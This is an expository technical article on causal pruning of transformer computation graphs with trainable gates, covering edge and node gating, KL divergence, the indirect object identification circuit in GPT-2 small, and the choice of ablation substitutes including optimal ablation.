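# Causal pruning of transformer computation graphs with trainable gates

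## What causal pruning does and the ideas it rests on

Causal pruning is a method for explaining what a trained neural network computes. A researcher starts with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and a set of inputs on which it does something of interest. The researcher then looks for the smallest part of the network that still gives the same answers on those inputs. If that part is small enough, a person can read it as an explanation of how the network produces its output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms people can follow.

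In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) go further than a diagram of surviving parts. They rewrite small transformers as programs in D-RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and then prune the programs. Because deleting a piece of such a program amounts to deleting a connection inside the network, they can borrow their pruning technique from earlier work on networks.

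Elsewhere in machine learning, pruning is usually meant to reduce the computation a model needs. *CausalGate* (Nair, Regmi and Rizk, 2026) switches off a language model's blocks one at a time, measures how much the output changes, and trains one number per block to reproduce the resulting ranking. It then skips the lowest-ranked blocks. On TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 44 such blocks, skipping 10% of them makes the model 1.08 times as fast but worsens its predictions, raising perplexity on the WikiText-2 corpus (lower is better) from 13.58 to 18.46. Skipping 20% makes it 1.20 times as fast and raises perplexity to 67.0. Skipping blocks this way doesn't make the remaining ones any easier to understand.

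Pruning for explanation removes much more of a model than ordinary pruning does and preserves much less of what the model can do. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for the single task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The pruned model would not be useful as a general language model. This kind of pruning need not save computation either, since searching for the connections to keep can take more memory than ordinary pruning.

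### The transformer as a computation graph

A language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Circuit research mostly describes the steps in between using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position to which every later component adds its output. A matrix called the unembedding converts the final sum into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

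Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), add to the stream. Attention heads move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It multiplies the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the products into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, applies a further matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while the values determine what it is. An MLP works on each position separately and passes the contents of the stream through a nonlinear function. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP. Each layer also first rescales its input (layer normalisation), which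 the equations here omit.

Since components only ever add to the stream, the input to any one of them is a plain sum of everything that came before. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out for a sequence of layers. With y₀ for the embedding, yⱼ for the output of layer j and fᵢ for the function that layer i computes:

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

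The input of the last layer includes a separate term for the output of each earlier layer, so the layers in between don't have to pass that output on. A later layer can cancel an earlier signal only by adding its negative. Researchers therefore draw a connection from each component to every component in later layers, not only to its neighbours. In the resulting computation graph, the components are vertices and the signals between them are edges, each running from a sending vertex to a receiving vertex. Conmy and colleagues note that a real implementation keeps only the running total and never handles these edges separately. The graph expresses the same arithmetic with a separate term for each edge, so each term can be removed individually.

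Conmy and colleagues give each head three receiving vertices, for its query, key and value, because a head may use one signal to determine where it attends and another to determine what it copies. A head in the first layer can receive only the embedding. Each preceding layer adds 13 possible senders (12 heads and an MLP), so a head in the twelfth layer has 1 + 11 × 13 = 144 senders for each of its three inputs. The whole model has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output, for a total of 32,491. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of components, which makes trying every combination of edges infeasible.

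One can also see what an edge carries without running the model. Components take their input from the stream and add to it through linear maps (again leaving layer normalisation aside), so one can multiply the sender's output matrix by the receiver's input matrix. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, describes how much of the sender's output the receiver picks up, however many layers lie between them.

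### Ablation, gates and circuits

Researchers test whether a signal matters by ablating it, which means replacing it with a substitute value, running the rest of the model as usual, and comparing the outputs. Ablating a whole component replaces its signal to every receiver, while ablating an edge replaces that signal in only one receiver's input sum. The substitute may be zero, an average, the value from a different input, or a trained constant, and the results depend heavily on the choice.

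A gate makes this replacement adjustable. In the form that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use, the receiver takes in

α · (original signal) + (1 − α) · (substitute)

where α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge is untouched, and at 0 the substitute has fully taken its place. A half-open gate explains nothing by itself. Intermediate values are useful because they let gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, adjust thousands of gates together in small steps. At the end every gate has to become a plain yes or no. The weights of the original model stay fixed throughout, so the training selects among computations that the model already contains, apart from whatever help the substitute values provide.

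The subgraph that remains after pruning is a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if one can corrupt every edge outside it and still get the model's outputs. Faithfulness is therefore how closely the circuit's outputs match the original model's, whether or not those are correct. A circuit that gives the correct answer where the full model makes a mistake is less faithful as a result. Li and Janson use this standard because they aim to interpret one particular model, though they note that scoring against the correct labels is a common alternative.

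The word "causal" refers to this use of intervention. One could instead rank components by observation, for instance by the size of their activations or how well these correlate with the answer. But later components may not use a large activation, and everything downstream may depend on a small one. Nair and colleagues compared the two approaches for compression. With 10% of TinyLlama's blocks removed, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 81.11 when they ranked blocks by activation size and 18.46 when they ranked them by the effect of switching them off. Although this comparison covers only one model and one fairly crude observational measure, the gap is large. The causal claim covers only the effect of replacing a particular signal with a particular substitute, in the model and on the inputs tested.

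### KL divergence

Comparing outputs requires a measure of distance between two probability distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P(t) for the probability that the original model gives to token t and Q(t) for the probability that the pruned model gives it. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

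Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the original model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A first pruned model outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The divergence is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats.

A second pruned model outputs (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), with the two leading tokens swapped:

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.877 − 0.251 + 0 ≈ 0.63 nats.

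The penalty for the second error is more than twenty times the penalty for the first. The order of the models also matters, though only slightly in this example. With the pruned model first, the first comparison gives 0.029. Conmy and colleagues put the original model first, which weights each token by the probability the original model gave it. The penalty is therefore largest when the pruned model gives almost no probability to a token that the original model gave a high probability.

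KL divergence and agreement on the top token can give different results. The first pruned model above still ranks the same token highest, so a count of matching predictions would show no damage. But if the original output is (0.51, 0.49) and the pruned output is (0.49, 0.51), the top token changes even though the KL divergence is less than 0.001 nats. The difference matters because Huang and colleagues train their gates on KL divergence, plus a penalty for each part kept, but judge the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the pruned model makes the same prediction as the original at every scored position. They require a match accuracy of at least 90%.

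### The standard test case

Much of the evidence about pruning methods comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Two names appear in a prompt, one of them appears again as the giver, and the model has to produce the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" should continue with "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task with prompts built from 15 sentence templates and random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

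Wang and colleagues then worked out by hand how the model does it. Their circuit of 26 attention heads finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. Some heads detect the duplicate. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. When they ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLPs, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

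This result gave researchers a detailed human analysis to compare with the output of automated methods, and Conmy and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues, and Li and Janson all test their methods on IOI. The task is also practical because the answer is a single token and swapping the names produces a matching prompt without the relevant information. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI because success is easy to score and because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong; its accuracy is 79.7% on the paper's own measure.

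Work on IOI also gave early evidence that ablation can miss parts a model uses. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which do not normally move the name, started doing so. Anyone judging by this drop alone would have classed the name movers as irrelevant. A small effect on removal shows that the model can do without a part, but not whether the intact model uses it.

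### The choices in order

Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as a fixed sequence: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choose how finely to divide the model, then remove whatever turns out to be unnecessary. Pruning with trainable gates keeps that order and adds some decisions of its own. Once the behaviour and the inputs are settled, they are these:

1. What a gate can cut. It may control a whole head, a single edge, or one term in a line of a program.
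2. What the receiver gets in place of a removed signal.
3. How to weigh faithfulness against size. The sparsity penalty, written λ, sets how much each surviving edge or component adds to the training loss.
4. How to train the gates so that they end up at 0 or 1, and not somewhere in the middle.
5. How to proceed when the graph is too large to write out. Huang and colleagues face this problem because the size of their programs grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.
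6. How to judge the circuit that comes out, including on grounds other than the quantity that the training minimised.

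## Choosing what each gate can remove

A gate can sit on a component (a node gate) or on the connection between two components (an edge gate). As with ablation, closing a node gate affects every later component, and closing an edge gate affects only one.

Suppose head A is in an early layer and heads B and C are in later ones. B needs A's output, but C works equally well without it. With edge gates, training can close the connection from A to C and keep the one from A to B, so the circuit shows that A matters through B. With node gates, A has to stay because B needs it, so C still receives A's output. The result is a list of surviving components, with no information about which depend on which. Closing every edge out of A has the same effect as closing A itself, so edge gates are strictly more expressive than node gates.

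Edge gates can also separate a head's query, key and value inputs. For example, an edge into the queries of IOI's name mover heads can show how other heads influence where those heads attend, which a list of heads can't show. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead gate whole paths through several heads and the products of queries with keys.

### Counting the graph

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so gating whole components takes 156 gates. The earlier total of 32,491 edges counts the senders to every input. Each input of a head in layer i has 1 + 13(i − 1) senders, which adds up to 870 over the 12 layers. Each layer has 12 heads with 3 inputs each, so 12 × 3 × 870 = 31,320 edges lead into heads. An MLP also receives the outputs of the heads in its own layer, so it has 13i senders, which adds up to 1,014 edges over all layers. The remaining 157 edges lead into the final output.

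Other ways of drawing the graph give very different edge totals. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports 2,041 edges for the same model, which is the total when all heads in a layer share a single input (870 + 1,014 + 157). A circuit of 58 edges is 2.8% of that graph but 0.18% of the larger one, so edge counts from papers with different conventions are not comparable.

| What one gate can remove | Candidates in GPT-2 small |
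|---|---|
| A head or an MLP | 156 |
| An edge, with one shared input for all heads in a layer | 2,041 |
| An edge, with one input per head | 11,611 |
| An edge, with separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 |
| An edge between hidden MLP neurons in different layers | about 623 million |

The last row is calculated from the 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP and the 66 pairs of layers. Even if we count only MLP neurons, neuron-to-neuron gates are impractical for an ordinary model of this size.

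Translating a circuit from one level to another also takes judgement. Conmy and colleagues converted into edges a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand for completing a war's end date with a year later than its start. The original description let all earlier layers feed the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These connections would have made up more than half the circuit's edges, so they kept only the ones from early MLPs, which left 262 edges in the circuit. A different compromise would have changed which circuit was treated as correct when evaluating automated methods.

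Edge gates use far more memory than node gates. A model with node gates can still keep one running sum, because every later component receives the same gated outputs. With edge gates, each of the 445 receiving vertices in GPT-2 small (432 head inputs, 12 MLPs and the final output) gets its own mixture of earlier outputs, so Bhaskar and colleagues store all the earlier outputs in a list and recombine them for each receiver. By the end of the model, the list holds 157 vectors per token where an ordinary model keeps one, and there is a second list when the substitutes come from a run on another prompt. Their graph of CodeLlama-13B has 3,872,820 edges, and each pruning run on it took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

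Bhaskar and colleagues put a gate on each component as well as each edge. An edge remains only if its own gate and the gate of the component it comes from are both open. With edge gates alone, it was difficult to remove enough of the graph during training. Closing a component's gate removes all its outgoing edges at once.

### Gating whole heads

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) puts one gate on each attention head and none on the MLPs. The gate multiplies the head's output, so a closed gate replaces it with zero. The method trains the gates to make the correct text in a dataset more probable, rather than to match the original model's output. It therefore needs no pairs of matching prompts and can use long answers, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Training this way also closes the gates of heads that make the model's answers worse. Pruning for faithfulness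 would keep those heads, because their errors are part of what the model does.

If a head has no effect on the loss, its gate receives no gradient and may stay open for that reason alone. Nam and colleagues solve this by fitting the gates several times. They first fit them without any added push, to get a common starting point. From there they run one fit with a weak push towards 1, which gives the values G⁺, and another with a weak push towards 0, which gives G⁻. Only the gate of a head that the task doesn't depend on should follow the push in both directions.

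| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10, for instance, scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.86 for irrelevance.

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, commonsense and mathematics datasets, with ten random seeds each. About 63% of heads were irrelevant (a score of at least 0.5) for syntax and 65% for commonsense questions, but only 39% for mathematics. To check the scores, they opened and closed heads in score order, keeping the remaining gates at their G⁺ values. The probability of the correct text fell when they removed facilitating heads, rose when they removed interfering ones and barely changed when they removed irrelevant ones.

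The heads that mattered varied considerably between seeds. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one run, but only 1.4% were in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, that are each sufficient for the task. A head's role in one run therefore depends on which other heads that run kept, and someone who fits the gates only once could easily mistake one sufficient set for the mechanism.

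Researchers can still use head gates to answer some fairly specific questions. In a variant of the method, Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates to preserve a model's performance when it had to follow an instruction and destroy it when it had to infer the same task from examples, or the reverse. They trained on five word tasks and tested on a sixth. When the sixth task was singular–plural conversion, gates trained to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy on examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0%. Gates trained to preserve instruction following lowered accuracy on examples to 0%, but also lowered accuracy on instructions to 21%. The two abilities appear to use partly separate heads, though how separate depends on the task. The gates don't show what any of these heads compute.

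### Gating down to single neurons

Conmy et al. and Bhaskar et al. treat an MLP as a single vertex, so a circuit that keeps an MLP keeps all of its neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) trains gates at several levels together, with gates for each layer's attention block and MLP block, for each head, and for single neurons in both kinds of block. GPT-2 small needs 55,465 gates, nearly all for neurons. If a block's gate is closed when training ends, the block is removed along with everything inside it.

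A closed gate passes on the component's output for a corrupted prompt, such as one in which a war started in 1901 where the original has 1950. The training loss combines three quantities:

(1 − λ) · (KL divergence + margin loss) + λ · (expected number of open gates)

The margin loss is max(0, m − d), where d is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one and m is a chosen margin. It is zero when the correct answer leads by at least m. Unlike the KL divergence, which rewards a circuit for behaving like the original model, the margin loss rewards it for favoring the correct answer.

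On IOI, the circuit found by Haider and colleagues left out half of the MLPs, 76% of the heads and 74% of the neurons in the MLPs' first layers. Edge pruning following Bhaskar and colleagues left out 43% of the heads and no MLPs. This comparison favours node gates, because Haider and colleagues count a component as removed from an edge circuit only when it has lost all its edges, so a single remaining edge keeps an MLP and all 3,072 of its hidden neurons.

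The edge circuits also stayed closer to the original model. Their KL divergence was 0.169 nats on IOI, against 0.466 for the node circuit, and 0.070 against 0.337 on a task about gendered pronouns. On the task with war dates the two were almost equal, at 0.044 and 0.048, even though the node circuit kept only 9 of the 144 heads. The node circuit for IOI also favoured the correct name by 5.0 logits on average, compared with 3.6 for the edge circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full model, on a different set of IOI prompts. The margin loss probably explains much of the node circuit's excess, because it can make a circuit favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does.

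Haider and colleagues report peak memory use of 6,270 MB, against 33,354 MB for edge pruning, and they could prune Llama 3.1 8B on a single 40 GB GPU. They also report a running time of 350 seconds against 2,756, but Bhaskar and colleagues had published exactly 2,756 seconds for their own run on an H100, so the comparison may mix different hardware.

Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their gates don't show which of the remaining components exchange information. When they count edges in their circuits, they assume that every remaining component connects to every later one. One remedy is to prune edges afterwards, when few components are left and edge pruning takes little memory. This removed a further 3.7 percentage points of the edges on IOI and 3.6 on the pronoun task.

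Gates can also remove parts smaller than neurons. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) describes DiscoGP, which learns gates for individual weights and for edges in GPT-2 small. Finer gates don't necessarily leave a circuit with fewer parts to understand, though. A neuron stays active until it has lost all its incoming weights, so removing individual weights rarely removes a neuron. When Haider and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI, it removed 59% of the heads but no more than 0.1% of the neurons in either layer of the MLPs.

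### Changing the model first

All the circuits above come from models whose weights stay fixed. An alternative is to train a model so that even simple gates leave a readable circuit. The resulting explanation applies to the new model but may not apply to an ordinary one.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then put a gate on every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel (one coordinate of a head's query, key or value) and every point where a layer reads a number from the residual stream or adds a number to it. Removing a node fixes it at its average value over the training data. The circuit's edges are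 the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Because each node has few connections, gating the nodes alone produces a detailed wiring diagram.

They tested this on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and pruned each model to the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same general prediction loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output as its value, to copy the type.

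Gao and colleagues also tested whether such a reading predicts anything new. Their circuit for closing nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. If this is correct, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made that mistake. This is stronger evidence for the reading than a low loss on the prompts used for pruning, because those prompts did not reveal the failure.

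Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. The pruning left some superfluous nodes, which they removed by hand, and they say pruning edges directly would be ideal. They also made a first attempt to connect sparse models to dense ones by training translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model's choice of quotation mark shifted, an encouraging but preliminary result.

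*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing model and makes only its attention sparse, using gates on the connections between tokens. For each head and each pair of positions i and j, the model draws a 0 or 1, with the probability of a 1 given by a sigmoid of the product of i's query and j's key. A 0 blocks the flow of information from j to i in that head. These gates depend on the input, whereas a gate in ordinary circuit pruning has one setting for a whole task. Draye and colleagues fine-tune the model's weights at the same time, minimising the number of open connections while keeping the prediction loss below a target.

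GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its attention connections active, while its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits by ranking heads and connections by the effect of replacing each one, without training any more gates. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections than the originals to account for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. On a task of copying a letter sequence, the number of heads needed in GPT-2 fell from 61 to 9.

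The abstract's "up to 100× fewer edges" refers to these links between tokens, not edges between components, so it isn't comparable to a reduction from 32,491. The much smaller reduction in heads is probably the better guide to how much less a person has to read.

*Circuit Condensation* reports a similar effect from training a model to concentrate one behaviour. At a matched accuracy of 95% on IOI, the retrained GPT-2 needed 58 edges, compared with 256 for the original. The smaller circuit may differ from the original model's mechanism, since training can change that mechanism.

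### One gate for all positions, or one for each

A transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, and most methods also give each gate one setting for all positions. But a head may be useful at only one token. In IOI, for example, a head that detects the repeated name matters at the repetition and possibly nowhere else. A shared gate can only keep or remove that head at all positions at once.

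*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) describes two errors that result from summing an edge's attribution scores across positions. These scores estimate how much replacing the signal on an edge would change the output. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can get a total score near zero and be discarded. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

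To measure the first error, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once not. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% when they repeated one ranking on different samples of prompts. The second error produced a similar gap, 17.5% against 3.6%. These figures are for attribution scores, but a shared trainable gate should have much the same problem because its gradient is a sum over positions.

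Giving each position its own copy of the graph avoids both errors but makes the graph much larger. For a prompt of 15 tokens, the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small become about 487,000, not counting the connections between positions, which are also needed because the key and value at one token affect a head's output at later ones. Despite the larger search, Haklay and colleagues matched the faithfulness of position-blind circuits on the war-date task with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also found better trade-offs between size and faithfulness on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B.

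Gates for individual positions are less general, because a gate for "position 7" makes sense only if the seventh token has the same role in every prompt. The war-date prompts meet this condition because they come from one template of fixed length, but most text doesn't. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and give each span one position in the graph. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose and apply the labels. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels, provided that the model also received information about which tokens most affected the output.

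The spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, so sentences that order the same parts differently need a separate analysis. There is also no general rule for choosing good spans. On Llama 3 8B, the automatic labels did slightly better than human labels designed for GPT-2 small, which suggests that the right way to divide a prompt into spans depends on the model as well as the task.

Gates shared across positions have neither restriction, and the circuit they leave runs on inputs of any length the model accepts. Gao and colleagues share gates across all positions, and their account of the bracket circuit covers lists of any length. With a separate gate for each position, the circuit would have no settings for positions past the end of the longest list in the pruning data.

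## Choosing what replaces a removed signal

Every pruning method has to choose a value to replace the signal removed when a gate closes. The receiving vertex's input is a sum, so leaving a term out is the same as setting it to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a head's output on real text always lies near some other vector, the later layers have adapted to that vector, and a zero may disturb them more than the loss of any information does.

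### The usual substitutes

In the table below, A(x) is the value of component A on input x, X′ is a random prompt from the dataset, E is the average over such prompts, and π(x) is a prompt that a researcher constructed to match x.

| Ablation | What replaces A(x) | Needs matching prompts | Depends on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | no | no |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | no | no |
| Resample | A(X′) | no | no |
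| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))] | yes | no |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + noise | no | yes |
| Optimal | a trained constant a* | no | no |

In counterfactual ablation, the matching prompt shares most of its tokens with x but lacks the information the task needs. In IOI, it is the same sentence with new names, none of which repeats. In the war-date task, its starting year ends in 01, which makes every completion equally valid. Some papers also call this resample ablation, but Li and Janson use that name only when the substitute comes from an unrelated prompt.

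Li and Janson call an ablation total if the substitute is independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Counterfactual ablation is partial. The matching IOI prompt has the same sentence structure, place and object as the original, so the substitute still carries this information, and a circuit can use it without containing the components that computed it. Noise also leaks information. On factual prompts, such as one asking for the Eiffel Tower's city, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject's tokens reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing them with a trained constant reduced it to 8.7%. This difference is what one would expect if some information about the subject survives the noise.

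Replacing a signal with its mean can still leak information about the prompt. Li and Janson compute a separate mean at each token position, so if one IOI prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own value. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Matching prompts are easy to build for IOI and war dates, but not for language in general. To study negation, one might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so the substitute for "city" comes from "a". Resample ablation has the same problem whenever prompts differ in structure. The war-date prompts all follow one template, and Li and Janson found circuits of 200 to 300 edges with a divergence of 0.056 nats under resample ablation and 0.021 under counterfactual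 ablation. The IOI prompts follow many templates, and circuits of 400 to 500 edges had a divergence of 1.779 nats under resample ablation and 0.191 under counterfactual ablation.

### Deletion and spoofing

A substitute can make the model's output worse by removing information that A(x) carried about the input, which Li and Janson call "deletion", or by inserting information that is false for that input, which they call "spoofing".

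Suppose a head signals which name occurs twice, and the prompt is the one in which Mary gives John the apple. If the signal disappears without a replacement, the later heads have no information about which name to avoid, and the model might split its probability between the two. If the replacement comes from a prompt where John is the repeated name, the later heads avoid John, and the model confidently answers "Mary". If it comes from a prompt about Alice and Bob, it points to a name that isn't in the text. This conflicts with the signals from the intact components, and the combination may be unlike anything that occurred in training.

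Li and Janson give a minimal numerical example. A model has two possible inputs and relies entirely on A to tell them apart, with output (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. If deleting A's information leads to the output (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence from the original is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If A(x′) replaces A(x), the model gives the correct label a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite. With slightly less extreme original outputs, (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the divergence is 0.64 nats when the output is (0.5, 0.5) and 4.50 nats when A(x′) replaces A(x). Resample ablation would insert the wrong input's value half the time, for an average of 2.25 nats, most of which is not due to lost information.

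Research on the importance of input features has long dealt with a related difficulty called the out-of-distribution problem, in which a model may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. Inside a network, it is hard to judge replacements by whether they resemble what the model saw in training. The other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any single one, so nearly every replacement creates a combination that never occurred before. Some of these combinations are harmless because later computation treats the old and new values alike. A replacement can also be an ordinary value but wrong for the current input, as in the two-input example.

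Training the model with dropout could instead make zero a neutral replacement. Dropout switches off random components during training, so the model learns to work without them. But this would change the model under study. It would also encourage several components to perform the same function, which makes a small circuit harder to find.

### Optimal ablation and the proof

Optimal ablation replaces A(x) with whichever constant does the least harm on average. Write M(x) for the full model's output, M(x, a) for its output when A has the value a, and L for the KL divergence between the two. The average loss with a fixed value a is

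g(a) = E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

and the optimal constant a* is the value that minimises g. Li and Janson call the increase in loss from an ablation its loss gap, Δ. Since the full model's divergence from itself is zero, the gap for optimal ablation is just g(a*).

They prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap. Any such method picks its substitute without regard to the input, possibly at random.

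1. Take one substitute a that the method might pick. Because the pick is independent of the input, the average loss over inputs is g(a).
2. The method's gap is therefore the average of g(a) over all the substitutes it might pick.
3. By definition, g(a) is at least g(a*) for every a, so this average is at least g(a*) as well.

Zero and mean ablation are special cases that always use the same value. The first step of the proof fails for counterfactual ablation, where the substitute depends on the input, so the proof does not show which of the two has the smaller gap.

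Every total ablation deletes all the information A carries about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any gap beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. Optimal ablation can still spoof to some extent, because a component that always carries strong and exact information may have no value that amounts to "unknown". The smallest gap measures how well the model could have done without A, which is the question they start from. The proof doesn't establish that this is the right measure of importance, and they acknowledge that importance has no fully precise definition.

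Mean ablation is the same as optimal ablation if everything after A is linear and the loss is squared distance, because the mean is then the best constant. Later layers in a transformer are far from linear, so the average of two useful values may not be useful.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP of GPT-2 small on its own, using IOI prompts.

| Ablation | Average gap (nats) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
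|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for two thirds of the median component's gap under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. In the comparison with counterfactual ablation, the median component has nearly the same gap under both methods, but the average gap is over eight times larger under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

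The last column compares the methods' rankings of the components. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods where good pairs exist, because the shared tokens limit contradictory signals. Optimal ablation uses no pairs, yet its ranking is the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907. That agreement doesn't establish which method is right where they differ.

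"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" pruned edges with trainable gates once for each type of ablation, using uniform gradient sampling, an algorithm it introduced. With 1,000 edges, the circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower divergence than those under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than those under mean ablation and 88% lower than those under resample ablation. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. These figures compare different circuits, because the pruning found a different one for each type of ablation.

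The choice of ablation also changes how hand-found circuits compare with pruned ones. Under the other three ablations, pruning produced circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones and much lower divergence, by 84–85% on IOI and 70–84% on war dates. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had only 29% lower divergence on IOI and 42% on war dates. Li and Janson argue that the researchers had studied these mechanisms so thoroughly that they had probably found the important components, and that the other ablations penalised their circuits for false signals from everything outside them. This is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-found circuits were good. Trained constants would also narrow the difference if they made up for parts that the researchers had missed.

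### Setting up and training the constants

The definition doesn't specify how many constants to train. Li and Janson use one per sending vertex, so every receiver with a closed edge from that vertex gets the same value, and closing all of a vertex's edges is still equivalent to closing the vertex. They represent a head's constant by 64 numbers, before the head's output matrix, so that it can only affect the parts of the residual stream that the head can write to. The constants for the embedding and each MLP have 768 numbers each. In GPT-2 small, this comes to 19,200 numbers. A separate constant for each edge would also carry no information about the input, but would require about 4.1 million numbers.

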